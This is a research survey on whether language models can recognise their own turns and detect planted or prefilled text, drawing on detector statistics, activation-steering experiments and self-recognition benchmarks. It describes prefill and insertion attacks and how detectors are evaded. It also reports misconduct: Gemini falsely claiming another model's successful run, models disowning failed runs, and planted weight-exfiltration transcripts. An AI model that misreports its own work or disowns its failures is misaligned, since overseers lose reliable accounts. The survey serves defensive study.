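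The true false positive rate is usually below $\alpha$. The last sum in the derivation is the chance that the other author's text would be flagged, so a test that detects that author only half the time has a false positive rate of at most $\alpha/2$. The product also tends to overshoot the threshold. A third rare name in a row takes it from 98 to 970, and the model draws three in a row once in a thousand times. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) replaces the inequality with an equation for replies of limited length. A checker that sets a maximum length in advance can then use a threshold lower than $1/\alpha$, but its false positive rate may exceed $\alpha$ if it continues past that length.

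The bound also fails if the checker has the wrong settings, because the bets are then unfair. At a temperature of 1.5, the rare names come up so often that each genuine name for a dog multiplies the product by about 5 on average.

### An unknown author, an unknown start

In practice, the distribution of the editor's text is unknown, so the checker has to use a guess, $r$. A poor guess leaves the false positive rate intact, because the derivation works for any $r$, but it makes edits harder to detect. For example, a checker whose $r$ is based on a novelist's prose may well miss an inserted line of code.

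There are several ways to hedge. The checker can average the products for ten candidate authors, which keeps the bets fair and loses at most a factor of ten compared with having known the best candidate. It can also adjust its guess as it reads, provided it fixes each bet before looking at the token. More generally, *Betting on Bets* (2026) describes multiplying any non-negative scores whose expected value is at most 1 under the hypothesis being tested, whatever came before. This makes it possible to bet on the tail probability and name no author at all. With the payoff

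$$f(u) = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{u}}$$

a tie-broken score of 0.0001 multiplies the product by 50 and a score of 1 halves it, and the average over uniform scores is 1. The checker is in effect betting on an author who favours the model's least likely tokens. That brings back the assumption behind the surprisal cue, but with its false positives under control.

Insertions that start partway through a reply are harder to detect. On genuine text the product usually shrinks, at an average rate per token that depends on how much the two authors differ. If its logarithm falls by half a nat per token, it drops 250 nats over 500 genuine tokens, and ten inserted tokens that add 3 nats each recover only 30.

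The checker can instead divide its initial stake among possible starting points and leave each share untouched until the text reaches that point. With 1,000 starting points, each share is a thousandth of the stake, so the text from the true start has to reach a likelihood ratio of 100,000, or 11.5 nats, before the total reaches 100 times the initial stake. Four tokens that the other author was each 20 times as likely to write are enough. The cumulative sums used to find short insertions are simpler, since they reset to zero whenever they fall too low. But Ville's bound doesn't apply to them, because each reset replaces the stake that was lost.

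No amount of ingenuity helps if the two authors write alike. When the other author is writing, the logarithm of the product grows on average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. At 1 nat per token, a ratio of 100 takes about five tokens, and at 0.01 nats it takes about 460. Radvand and colleagues give a lower bound that applies to every possible test. For authors who draw each of $N$ tokens independently from fixed distributions with divergence $D$,

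$$\text{false positive rate} + \text{miss rate} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{-ND}$$

If $D$ is 0.01 nats, no test on 100 tokens can bring the two rates below a combined 18%.

Radvand and colleagues also tried likelihood comparisons on real models. Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon and Qwen each wrote 300-token continuations of news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, and the test attributed each text to the model under which it was least surprising. For most combinations of model and text type, the test misattributed at most 4% of a model's own texts, but for Llama 3 it misattributed 14% of the news texts and 10% of the Wikipedia texts. Radvand and colleagues attribute this to Llama 3's similarity to Llama 2. That can only be part of the explanation, because on the news articles the test wrongly attributed texts to Falcon at the same 2% rate as to Llama 2, and nearly all the misattributed texts were Llama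 3's.

### Detectors of machine-written text

Detectors of machine-written text have the same problem. A simple detector measures a text's average surprisal under a language model, which is usually higher for human writing than for machine writing. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) shows how this method can mistake machine writing for human writing, using a GPT-4 passage about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. A user had asked for that subject, so the words were likely when GPT-4 wrote them. Scored without the request, the passage has higher average surprisal than typical human text.

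Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, had already tried a correction that amounts to standardised excess surprisal with the sign reversed, summed over a passage:

$$d = \frac{\sum_t (H_t - s_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

They seem to have been surprised by how well the combination worked, since earlier detectors had used surprisal and entropy separately for years. Using smaller public models for scoring, the method detected 87% of ChatGPT's stories while wrongly flagging 1% of the human text.

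In tests by Bao and colleagues, machine passages scored around 3 and human passages around 0. The machine score is odd, because text sampled from the same distribution that scores it should average 0. Bao and colleagues attribute the gap to machines favouring likely words, but a model sampled at temperature 1 favours them only as much as its own probabilities do. A score of 3 means that the text was more predictable than the scoring distribution implied, which could happen if the software had removed the least likely words before sampling. The human score is easier to explain, because training on human writing pushes a model's average surprisal on that writing to about the level its own entropy predicts. If removing unlikely words explains the machine score, the detector may partly be picking up sampling settings, and text sampled with nothing removed could score much closer to human text.

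Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues built, uses a ratio and two closely related models:

$$B = \frac{-\sum_t \ln p_2(x_t)}{-\sum_t \sum_v p_1(v) \ln p_2(v)}$$

Binoculars divides a text's surprisal under one model by that model's expected surprisal if a second model had written each token. When the two models are the same, the denominator is the model's entropy. The capybara passage scored 0.73, well below 0.901, the cutoff under which a text is classified as machine-written. Hans and colleagues report that Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts and misclassified 0.01% of human texts as machine-written.

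Binoculars gave the US Constitution a score of 0.76, because models have largely memorised it, and classified 3 of 11 famous texts as machine-written. A surprisal-based check on an assistant turn would likewise miss an inserted quotation that the model has memorised. Binoculars also often classified machine text as human in Bulgarian and Urdu, which the underlying Falcon models handle poorly.

In this literature, including the experiments by Radvand and colleagues, a "false positive" is a human text wrongly attributed to a machine. When a model judges its own turns, an 87% recognition rate means it misclassifies 13% of the text it wrote as someone else's.

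### Newer detectors

Guo and colleagues compared three detectors in 2026, using the model that had written each text to score it. One was Fast-DetectGPT. Another, Lastde++ from 2025, looks at how token probabilities fluctuate along the text. Their own, Uncertainty++, computes the excess only over the least likely tokens, compares it with what the model's own draws would give for such tokens, and adds a measure of entropy. With thresholds that credited 1% of human texts to the model, the detectors disowned these shares of the models' own texts:

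| Detector | News | Wikipedia paragraphs | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 31% | 24% | 21% |
| Lastde++ | 19% | 15% | 9% |
| Uncertainty++ | 17% | 16% | 6% |

Even the best of these scores would be a poor basis for accusing anyone of tampering, partly because the thresholds are set to avoid attributing human text to a machine. Someone more worried about rejecting turns the model really wrote would set the thresholds to attribute more text to the model, and would then miss more insertions.

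Subtracting the entropy can help or hurt detection. Radvand and colleagues compared scores with, again, at most 1% of human texts misjudged. On Wikipedia-style text by Qwen, average surprisal alone recognised 1% of the model's passages, Binoculars 26%, and average excess surprisal 72%. On stories by Llama 3, average surprisal alone recognised all of the model's passages, and average excess surprisal only 90%. Perhaps the model was also more uncertain when reading the human stories, and subtracting the entropy removed a difference that helped distinguish them from its own.

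Unusual decoding settings can ruin these scores. Radvand and colleagues also report results from RAID, a large public collection of human and machine text. Some of the machine text was generated with a repetition penalty, which makes words that have already appeared less likely. For base models with public weights, adding the penalty to random sampling cut the share of machine texts that Binoculars recognised from 72% to 0.6%, with 5% of human texts misjudged. Fast-DetectGPT fell from 80% to 0.6%. Radvand and colleagues suggest that the penalty forces unlikely words into predictable contexts, which raises surprisal but not entropy. That should have hurt their own score too, but the share it recognised rose from 54% to 73%.

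Hidden instructions remain a problem even for scores designed with the capybara in mind. Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026), in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, had five chat models write to instructions and then scored the results with a small model that saw only the text. They measured the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Score | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.59 |
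| Binoculars | 0.60 |
| Average surprisal | 0.77 |
| Average entropy | 0.81 |
| Their own score, RelPPR | 0.87 |

The normalised scores did worse than the plain surprisal they were meant to improve on. When one of the models wrote with instructions instead of continuing a text, the expected surprisal in Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars fell while the actual surprisal hardly changed, so its text looked more human. An assistant turn scored without its system prompt could be misjudged in the same way. RelPPR avoids this problem by measuring how sharply entropy rises and falls along the text, without directly using the surprisal of each chosen token. It scored only 0.56 on answers about biomedical research, and Wang, Rushing and colleagues warn that it may wrongly flag human technical writing.

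Chen and Khisti (2026), in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence*, noticed that language models tend to follow a surprising token with a very predictable one more than people do. Their detector sorts surprisals into a few levels, counts how often one level follows another, and compares the counts with those from known human and machine texts. Chen and Khisti prove that the resulting score is a log-likelihood ratio under a simplified model in which each level depends only on the one before. The detector has to learn the other author's patterns from samples of that author's writing, which is feasible for humans in general but much less feasible for whoever edited a particular conversation.

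*Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2024) applies the betting approach to a stream of texts from one unknown source, such as a social media account. It adjusts the bet after each text and keeps the false alarm rate for the whole stream below a chosen level. The method treats the texts as independent draws from the same source, so it suits a series of posts better than a short insertion in a single reply.

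All these detectors, except those in Radvand and colleagues' four-model comparison, are designed to distinguish machine text from human text. A model judging its own turn has to distinguish its own text from everyone else's, including other models'. Hans and colleagues count it as a strength that Binoculars recognises text from many models without knowing which one wrote it. But this is a weakness if a developer pastes a reply by GPT-5.2 into Claude's turn, because Binoculars could correctly identify the text as machine-written without showing that Claude didn't write it.

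## Whether models' verdicts depend on surprisal

An outside checker can compute all these scores, but models may judge their own earlier turns some other way. If they use something like surprisal, they should make the same false positives as a surprisal cue, with more of them at high temperatures and in long replies. If they use style, or whether the text fits what they were about to say, they will make different mistakes.

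### A word that Claude hadn't chosen

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey showed Claude a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. Lindsey then filled in a random word, such as *bread*, as Claude's answer and asked whether Claude had meant to say it or had said it by accident. Claude usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

A random word has a very high surprisal, so a surprisal cue would explain this reply. But Claude might have noticed only that *bread* had nothing to do with the sentence. To find out what the reply depended on, Lindsey altered Claude's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer inside the network. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activations that appears when Claude is about to talk about bread, then added this pattern while Claude was reading the original sentence, before the planted word. Claude then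 sometimes claimed that it had meant to say *bread* and made up a reason why the sentence had brought the word to mind.

Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentence and word, and had another Claude model judge whether each reply called the word an accident. Adding the matching pattern made Claude Opus 4.1 call the word an accident less often, but only at layers around the middle of the network. As a control, Lindsey added the pattern for an unrelated word, to test whether any disturbance would have the same effect. In a second control, Lindsey added the matching pattern later, while Claude was reading the question about whether it had meant the word, and this produced no similar reduction. Claude's verdict therefore depended partly on what its activations contained before the word appeared.

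Lindsey suggests that part of the network estimates how likely the word was, given those earlier activations. That would be close to a surprisal cue, with the probability coming from the model's own earlier prediction. However, the experiment doesn't show that the activations hold anything as detailed as probabilities. A record of the intended word, or just of the topic, could produce the same result. Also, every word in the three conditions was planted, so the experiment gives no false positive rate.

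In a second post, kindgracekind objects that altering the activations may change only the later report. Claude might not react to *bread* when it first reads the word, and might look back for an explanation only when someone asks. The post proposes two tests that don't modify the network. A researcher could have a model write some text, put extra spaces in front of it, and check whether the model became worse at finding insertions. The wording and style would be unchanged, but the text would no longer be at the positions where the model had made its predictions. A researcher could also have two models look for insertions in each other's text as well as their own. As kindgracekind concedes, a model that did better on its own text might do so just because it knows its own style. The post reports no results for either test.

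Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, asked ten public models Lindsey's question and traced their denials largely to safety training. However, the Gemma models also disowned harmless planted text more often than their own.

### An internal signal for surprise

G. and Lindsey looked for surprisal inside Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They grouped the activations at one layer by the surprisal of the token the model had just read, and averaged each group. The averages formed a curve ordered from expected to surprising tokens. Pushing the model's activations towards the surprising end raised the entropy of its next prediction, and pushing them towards the expected end lowered it.

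They found a similar curve for entropy, but pushing the activations along it barely changed the model's output. Across a range of almost 1 nat, the entropy of chat replies moved by only 0.04 nats. The surprise signal passed this test and the entropy signal failed it, so a network's activations can reflect a quantity that the network doesn't use.

The linear relation that can make unlikely tokens cluster has a slope $a$, which measures how strongly entropy changes with a token's excess surprisal. The term $\beta$ is the relative change in entropy after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Because the relation divides the excess by the entropy, the same excess has a larger relative effect when the model was confident.

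G. and Lindsey fitted this line to the start of chat replies and to ordinary web text. The value of $a$ was similar in both, but $\beta$ was close to zero on web text and strongly negative in chat. The chat model therefore became more confident after the first token of a reply unless that token was much more surprising than expected.

Suppose $a$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ is −0.3 when the model names the dog. If the next token is *Max*, entropy falls by 39%, from 0.79 nats to 0.48. If it is *Biscuit*, entropy rises by 48%, to 1.16 nats. Excess surprisal averages zero over the model's own draws, so the average change is $\beta$, a fall of 30%.

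A verdict based on excess surprisal would avoid some of the mistakes of a fixed threshold, but *Biscuit* would still look suspicious, and equally so whether the model had sampled it or someone had typed it in.

Surprisal may help models respond differently to their own writing. G. and Lindsey had five chat models read answers to the same 20 questions, and each had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The difference was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. A model's own text is less surprising to it, which would keep its entropy low. But becoming more confident is different from stating who wrote a text, which G. and Lindsey tested separately.

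### Changing the verdict without changing the answer

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct received open-ended requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it was interesting. The instructions warned that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. Llama had to answer the request, check its answer for odd phrasing or signs of another writer, and end with a verdict on whether the beginning was prefilled.

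In one test, Llama answered freely and would normally have said, correctly, that nothing was prefilled. G. and Lindsey then replaced the intermediate results Llama had stored while reading the user's request with those from a more specific request, such as one to describe haggis. The answer stayed the same, but Llama now said that the beginning of the answer was prefilled.

This worked for all eight topics they tried, including foods, sports and philosophers, but they counted a topic as a success if it worked with any of several starting points for the swap. With the same starting point for every topic, it worked for five of the eight.

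The swap also worked in the other direction. For five topics, the researchers planted a short opening, such as one about haggis after a request to think of a food. Llama gave the "prefilled" verdict a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. When they swapped in the stored results from a request that matched the opening, such as one to describe haggis, that probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth, chemical elements.

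The timing of the swap suggests that the verdict doesn't come from the surprise signal. The swap could change the verdict even if it began only when Llama started to examine its answer. By then, Llama had already processed every token of the answer following the original request, and the swap didn't change anything it had stored about how surprising each token was.

G. and Lindsey also split the effect of the swap into the part along the activation directions that represent surprise and entropy, and the part containing everything else. Applying only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while applying only the second had the full effect of the swap. So in this test, the swap didn't affect Llama's stated verdict through the signal that controlled its confidence.

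That doesn't rule out every kind of probability judgement. After the swap, Llama in effect processes a request to describe haggis followed by an answer about some other food. That answer is very improbable, so the verdict would also change if Llama made a fresh estimate of its probability. It would also change if Llama only detected that the answer was off topic. Lindsey's earlier idea of a likelihood check could therefore still be right, provided the check happens when someone asks and doesn't use the surprise signal. The result also supports kindgracekind's suspicion that altered activations can work by changing the report.

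Llama's explanations don't reliably show what decided its verdicts. In one example with a planted opening, it wrote that a phrase seemed more poetic than its usual tone, which is the kind of evidence it was instructed to look for. But the swap could reverse a verdict without changing a word of the answer, so a difference in style can't explain the reversal.

The eight induced verdicts are false positives because Llama had written the whole answer, and they didn't depend on Llama sampling an unlikely token. An application that rewrote a user's earlier request might cause the same mistake without access to the network. It is hard to estimate how often this would happen in practice because the evidence comes from one older model, a handful of short requests, and instructions that made a prefill as likely as not.

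### Perplexity and style

An earlier experiment tested average surprisal more directly. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) showed the model two texts and asked which one it had written. They also computed each text's perplexity, the exponential of its average surprisal.

Perplexity would have helped the model recognize its own text. In one dataset, where the model and a human had each continued the same passage, the model's version had the lower perplexity in 99% of pairs. Yet when the model judged those texts one at a time, it rated its own version as more likely to be its own in only 66% of pairs. Across all the datasets and rival authors, the correlation between relative perplexity and the model's choices never exceeded 0.16, and it was usually in the wrong direction. If anything, the model was slightly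 more likely to claim a text that it found more surprising.

The model used length as a clue until Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed the texts to the same length. They also found a direction in its activations that strongly affected whether it claimed a text as its own. Cheerful, conversational texts scored high along that direction and unpleasant or technical ones scored low, which suggests that the model's verdicts depended partly on whether a text sounded like a chat assistant.

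These results concern a small model from 2024, and the texts appeared inside a question instead of in the assistant's turn. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so one wildly improbable word hardly changes it in a long text. A model that rejected any text containing such a word might therefore show the same weak correlation with perplexity.

More recent models differ in which clues they use. Wang and colleagues had each model write passages to be planted in its own turn, then had other models rephrase them without changing their arguments. Rephrasing multiplied the odds of disowning a passage by 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. (If a model disowned 10% of the original passages, multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise that to 34%.) Rephrasing made no detectable difference for Gemini 3 Flash, but its odds of disowning a passage were 3.7 times as high when the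 passage argued against its usual preference.

Another model's phrasing and an uncharacteristic opinion would both tend to raise surprisal, so a surprisal cue could explain either result. It less easily explains why Gemini reacted to the opinion but not the phrasing, unless the rephrasing added very little surprisal for Gemini. Wang and colleagues tested only behavior and leave the mechanism open.

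### Very unlikely words that models claimed

High surprisal was not enough to make models disown a word in Cetoli's *Sleight of Word* benchmark, where swapping *the* for words such as *scarf* did not produce many accusations. Cetoli ran 10,100 trials on each of 19 models and compared the average surprisal of the eight tokens after each swap with the average in an undisturbed answer.

Surprisal rose in all 19 models, by between 0.06 and 0.54 nats, but fewer than 0.1% of replies stated that a word had been substituted. The share of replies that remarked on something out of place ranged from 1% to 46% across models. This share was not higher in models with a larger rise in surprisal, and the correlation between the two was about −0.2. For example, gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise, 0.54 nats, and 13% of its replies remarked on the odd word, compared with 46% for Qwen2.5-14B, which had a rise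 of only 0.18 nats.

The rise in surprisal is weak evidence that a model has noticed anything. A text predictor usually becomes less certain after a nonsensical word, whether or not it represents the word as a mistake. Accusations are rare, and even their low count may be too high. In one reply that received the strictest label, Qwen2.5-72B, which had listed *hammock* among the days of the week, wrote that it should be replaced with *Sunday*. This reply corrects the word but doesn't accuse anyone of having changed it.

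When models commented on the odd word, they often described it as their own. After the swaps to *scarf*, Gemma 3 27B wrote that it "was trying to be playful". In another trial, Qwen2.5-72B apologized for writing *rowboat* and gave what it had meant to write. Other replies attributed the word to a typo or a mistake in the user's question.

These models made the opposite error to a false positive by taking responsibility for words they hadn't chosen. They might not have done so if they had been asked who wrote the words. Still, the benchmark suggests that a very improbable word seldom makes a model volunteer that someone else wrote it. If the model had drawn the word by chance, calling it a slip would be close to the truth. The benchmark can't show how models react to such draws, because Cetoli had them always choose their most likely token.

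### Plans that chance can break

A model that compares its text with a plan could avoid many of the false positives expected from a surprisal cue. Suppose the model is about to state a conclusion and gives *so* a probability of 0.99 and *thus* 0.001. If it samples *thus*, the surprisal is 6.9 nats, but the argument continues as planned and the model has no reason to treat the word as someone else's. The same is true of many unlikely tokens that only vary the phrasing.

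But a model can also depart from its plan by chance. G. and Lindsey sampled 50 answers to each of their eight open-ended requests, at temperature 1, and found that the chat model's answers covered far fewer topics than the base model's. They interpret this as a sign that the chat model has largely chosen its topic before writing the first token. Suppose it plans to write about pizza and does so in 49 answers out of 50, but draws *sushi* in the other one. The surprisal of *sushi* would be 3.9 nats, so a threshold of 6.9 nats would not flag it, but a comparison with the plan could lead the model to disown it.

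The haggis experiment suggests that a model could mistake its own unlikely tokens for someone else's text. Haggis is a good answer to a request to think of a food, yet Llama tended to label an opening about it as text it hadn't written. If Llama had sampled that opening itself, it would have had the same text and the same stored results to judge from, so it would have labeled its own words that way just as often.

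A low-probability *Wait* or *But* in the middle of a chain of reasoning poses a similar problem. The word may begin a correction the model hadn't planned, and the correction may be right. A model that disowned the correction because it was unplanned might return to the original mistake. The model's plan may also change as soon as it reads the new word, in which case everything afterwards would fit the new plan. The haggis experiment doesn't settle this, because it concerns the opening of an answer and a question asked soon after.

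### Guessing the temperature

A model could make fewer of these mistakes if it could account for how random its sampling was. At a high enough temperature, a rare name such as *Biscuit* would be unremarkable. Models don't receive their temperature as an input, but they might be able to infer it from what they have written.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether the model's temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered that the temperature was low. At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered that the temperature was high. Comșa and Shanahan call this a minimal form of introspection, because the temperature affected the sentence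 and the sentence affected the answer. They offer these as examples and did not set out to measure how often the model's answers were correct.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) asked four GPT and Gemini models, run at temperatures from 0 to 2, to write sentences that were factual, "crazy" or in no particular style, and to say whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. In a second test, the models judged whether sentences had been written at a low or high temperature. They did no better than guessing, and no better on their own sentences than on those of other models.

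The models seem to have judged how strange a sentence was without allowing for the user's request for something strange. That is the same mistake as scoring the capybara story without the request that led to it, although here the models could see the request. A model that can't tell whether a sentence is strange because of the request can't use its temperature to decide how many unlikely words to expect. The test was hard because a single sentence may contain few tokens that reveal the temperature. Newer models might do better with a longer text.

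Both studies concern temperature rather than authorship. Wang and colleagues asked models about their own replies, but sampled them all at a temperature of 1 and didn't separate replies with very unlikely tokens from the rest. None of these experiments isolates the model's own unlikely tokens, and none combines varying temperatures with questions about who wrote the text.

### Using planted words to measure false positives

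Researchers could fill this gap without waiting for rare draws. Because the network reacts to a token in the same way whether chance or a person put it there, a planted token can stand in for a real draw. Let $d_v$ be the chance that the model disowns its turn when token $v$ appears at a given position and the model then continues by itself. If the model draws $v$ with probability $q_v$ under the actual sampling settings, the false positive rate for turns sampled from that position onwards is

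$$\sum_v q_v\, d_v$$

For the dog's name at temperature 1, suppose the model disowns the turn 80% of the time after any rare name and never after *Max*. The false positive rate is then 8%. If the model disowns the turn at that rate after only ten of the hundred rare names, the ones that don't suit the story, the false positive rate is 0.8%. A rule that flagged every rare name by its surprisal would have a false positive rate of 10% in either case.

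The formula also shows why Lindsey's results don't imply frequent false positives. If *bread* had a probability of one in a million, even a model that always disowned it would make that mistake only once in a million draws. The error would be common only if the model also disowned a large share of the many other words it might draw.

G. and Lindsey already used the method this test needs when they measured changes in entropy with tokens from twenty different ranks in the model's own distribution. A researcher could add the same range of tokens to a context, let the model finish its reply each time, and ask the model whether it wrote the whole turn. Comparing unlikely synonyms with equally unlikely changes of topic would help show whether the verdict depends on surprisal or on the plan. Repeating the calculation with the probabilities for several temperatures would show how the false positive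 rate changes, if the researcher also generated the rest of each reply at the matching temperature.

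## How often models disown turns they wrote

Several studies have asked models about unaltered turns and measured how often the models disowned their own text, though none tested unlikely tokens in the way just described. The false positive rate per turn ranges from 0% to well over half, depending on the task and the wording of the question.

### Short questions about preferences

Wang and colleagues found the lowest rates. They asked eight models to choose between everyday alternatives, such as knitting a scarf or folding origami. After each reply, they told the model that someone might have inserted some of its earlier text. The model then had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

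Claude Opus 4.5 never disowned a genuine turn, but it missed most of the insertions. When the planted text argued against its usual preference, it detected 34% of insertions in its reasoning, 35% of those at the start of its answer and 9% of those in an earlier turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected more, including 66% of the planted answer openings, but it disowned 2.6% of its genuine turns in the answer-opening condition and 4.0% in the earlier-turn condition. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate of disowning genuine turns, 7.9% in the reasoning condition.

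A rate of 0% means little if the model almost never answers "not me". DeepSeek V3 was also at or near 0%, but when the researchers had the planted text rewritten in pirate dialect, it claimed all 2,076 passages as its own. Opus 4.5 disowned 93% of its pirate passages, so its 0% is much better evidence that it can recognise its own turns. (Pirate talk is a very improbable way to answer a question about hobbies, so DeepSeek's verdicts can't depend much on surprisal, unless the dialect drew it into playing along.)

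The result for Opus is also evidence against a simple surprisal cue. The genuine replies were sampled at temperature 1, so some probably contained unlikely tokens. If Opus judged a genuine reply to each of the 652 questions in its set, zero mistakes would put its true error rate below about 0.5% per turn, with 95% confidence. With replies of 100 tokens, a cue that judged every token separately would then need a false positive rate below about one in 20,000 per token. Some replies were much shorter (one was just "Off"), which loosens this limit.

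### Only settled preferences

Wang and colleagues started with 1,527 questions and had each model answer seven rephrasings of each. They kept a question for a model only if that model chose the same option all seven times. This left 43% of the questions for Opus 4.5 and 23% for DeepSeek V3.

The filter is needed because researchers have to know which opinion a model holds before they can plant a different one. But it removes many of the questions to which a model sometimes gives an answer that is unlikely for it. If a model picks origami 99% of the time, the question has a 93% chance of passing. At 90% the chance falls to 48%, and at 70% to about 8%.

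A genuine reply in this test therefore nearly always gives the model's usual answer. That probably makes Opus less likely to disown it, since the odds of Opus disowning a planted passage were 1.7 times as high when the passage argued against its preference. If Opus chose knitting on one draw in ten, that reply would also go against its preference, but the filter would probably have removed the question.

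To check whether the consistency of a preference mattered, the researchers grouped questions by how many of the seven answers agreed and planted opposing text in each group. Opus detected about the same share of planted text in every group, although it was easier to sway when its preference was weak. The test covered only planted text, so it doesn't show whether Opus would disown more of its own replies on questions where its preference is weak.

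### Warning the model in advance

In another test, Opus 4.5 had a system prompt with a warning that someone might have inserted text to steer it and an instruction not to second-guess every turn. With this prompt, Opus detected 24 to 28 percentage points more of the opposing insertions and still rarely answered "not me" about genuine turns.

The warning did make Opus less likely to stick to its own answers. In the earlier-turn condition, Opus has already answered when the user asks for one final choice. When the first answer was genuine, Opus moved away from it in about 1% of conversations without the warning and in 12% with it. These changes are false positives for resistance, since Opus could change its answer without denying that it had written the first one. But users may find a model that abandons its own sound answers this often as troublesome as one that disowns them.

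Wang and colleagues describe the change as over-correction towards the model's usual preference. That is hard to reconcile with their filter, because the first answer should nearly always have matched that preference already. Their judge also counted hedging as moving away, so perhaps the warning mostly made Opus less willing to commit.

### Long coding tasks

The same researchers also had six models produce longer transcripts, including runs on 50 software repair tasks from SWE-bench. They saved and reloaded the transcripts, then asked models about their own runs and those of other models. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" for almost all the coding runs, including most of those in which it had solved the task itself.

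The study's main measure for these transcripts, balanced accuracy, can hide such errors. It is the average of two shares: genuine transcripts that the model claims and other models' transcripts that it disowns. A model that always answers "not me" scores 50%, with a false positive rate of 100%. A model that always answers "me" also scores 50%, with a false positive rate of 0%. If $B$ is the balanced accuracy, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false positive rate, then

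$$D - F = 2B - 1$$

so the score fixes only the difference between the two rates. It does limit how high the false positive rate can be, since the detection rate can't exceed 100%. For Opus 4.6 on the coding runs, the four wordings of the question gave these results:

| What the question said | Balanced accuracy | Highest possible false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Did you generate the messages, or were they inserted? | 54.3% | 91% |
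| Did you write every word? (no mention of insertion) | 52.7% | 95% |
| Named prefill attacks and asked for reasoning first | 78.0% | 44% |
| Explained prefill attacks and listed signs of one | 86.3% | 27% |

With a score of 54.3%, Opus could have disowned none of its own runs and 8.6% of the others, or 90% of its own and 98.6% of the others. With a score of 86.3%, it disowned at most about 27% of its own. Most of the false positives must therefore have come from the wordings that scored near 50%. Most probably came from the one that offered insertion as an alternative, because models seldom doubted a transcript when the question didn't mention insertion.

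Opus 4.6 seems to have made fewer false accusations when the question explained tampering in detail. The transcripts were the same under every wording, so a surprisal cue with a fixed threshold would have produced the same verdicts each time.

No wording was best for every model. Opus 4.5 scored 80.0% on the coding runs with the question that worked badly for Opus 4.6, and 52.2% when asked to reason. Sonnet 4.5 did best with reasoning, at 81.3%, and worst with the detailed explanation, at 67.0%.

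A score below 50% is more informative about false positives, because it means the model disowned its own transcripts more often than other models'. GPT-5.2 scored 41.0% on the coding runs when asked whether the messages were generated or inserted. Its false positive rate was therefore at least 18%, although the true figure could be several points lower because the test included only 50 of its own runs.

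Some of these mistakes may come from an ambiguous question rather than a failure to recognize the text. The model had generated the genuine transcripts, but software had also inserted them into the new conversation. If the question asks whether the model wrote a transcript or software inserted it, neither answer is fully correct, and a model that takes "you" to mean the present conversation could reasonably answer "not me".

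### Claiming success

Some models were more likely to claim a coding run as their own if it had succeeded. Wang and colleagues call this a success bias and found it most clearly in Gemini and GPT-5.2. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro read a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fixed a bug and passed the test. Gemini answered "me" and said it remembered the whole thinking process.

If the bias extends to a model's own runs, the runs it wrongly disowns will be concentrated among its failures, where a user most needs it to accept that the mistake was its own. A model might also disown a failed run for a better reason, such as errors it seldom makes, but the user is affected in the same way.

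A similar problem affects transcripts of serious misconduct, such as an agent copying its own weights without permission. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of planted transcripts of this kind. The researchers had no comparable misconduct by Opus itself to use as a control, so they couldn't calculate a false positive rate. The result therefore doesn't show whether Opus recognised the insertions or would have disowned anything shameful.

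### The reasons Opus gave

When Wang and colleagues let Opus 4.5 reason before it answered "me" or "not me", it explained its verdicts. They had another Claude model sort 2,322 explanations from cases where Opus had concluded that someone had tampered with its text. The model sorted them by the reasons they gave, and an explanation could give several.

| Reason cited | All | Reasoning | Answer opening | Earlier turn |
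|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual structure | 58.8% | 97.0% | 21.4% | 2.8% |
| Voice unlike its own | 47.7% | 25.3% | 76.6% | 68.5% |
| Experiences or tastes it doesn't have | 28.3% | 7.7% | 57.2% | 43.5% |
| Contradiction between parts | 20.5% | 15.9% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| Answers a different question | 8.4% | 1.6% | 20.3% | 9.8% |
| Corrupted text | 2.0% | 0.1% | 6.8% | 0.0% |

Corrupted text is the closest category to a stray improbable token. Opus cited it in only 2% of cases, nearly all of which had planted answer openings. In one of these, Opus pointed to missing spaces after punctuation, at least some of which could have arisen where the planted text met the continuation.

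That low share doesn't mean that Opus would ignore an odd token. The planted passages were fluent, so there was little corruption to find. If a server fault put a Thai character into an English answer, Opus might well cite it every time. An unlikely but sensible word could also have contributed to the impression of a foreign voice. The table does suggest that Opus mostly justified its verdicts by features of whole passages, as far as its explanations can be trusted. (In the haggis experiment, Llama's explanations were a poor guide to what had decided its verdicts.)

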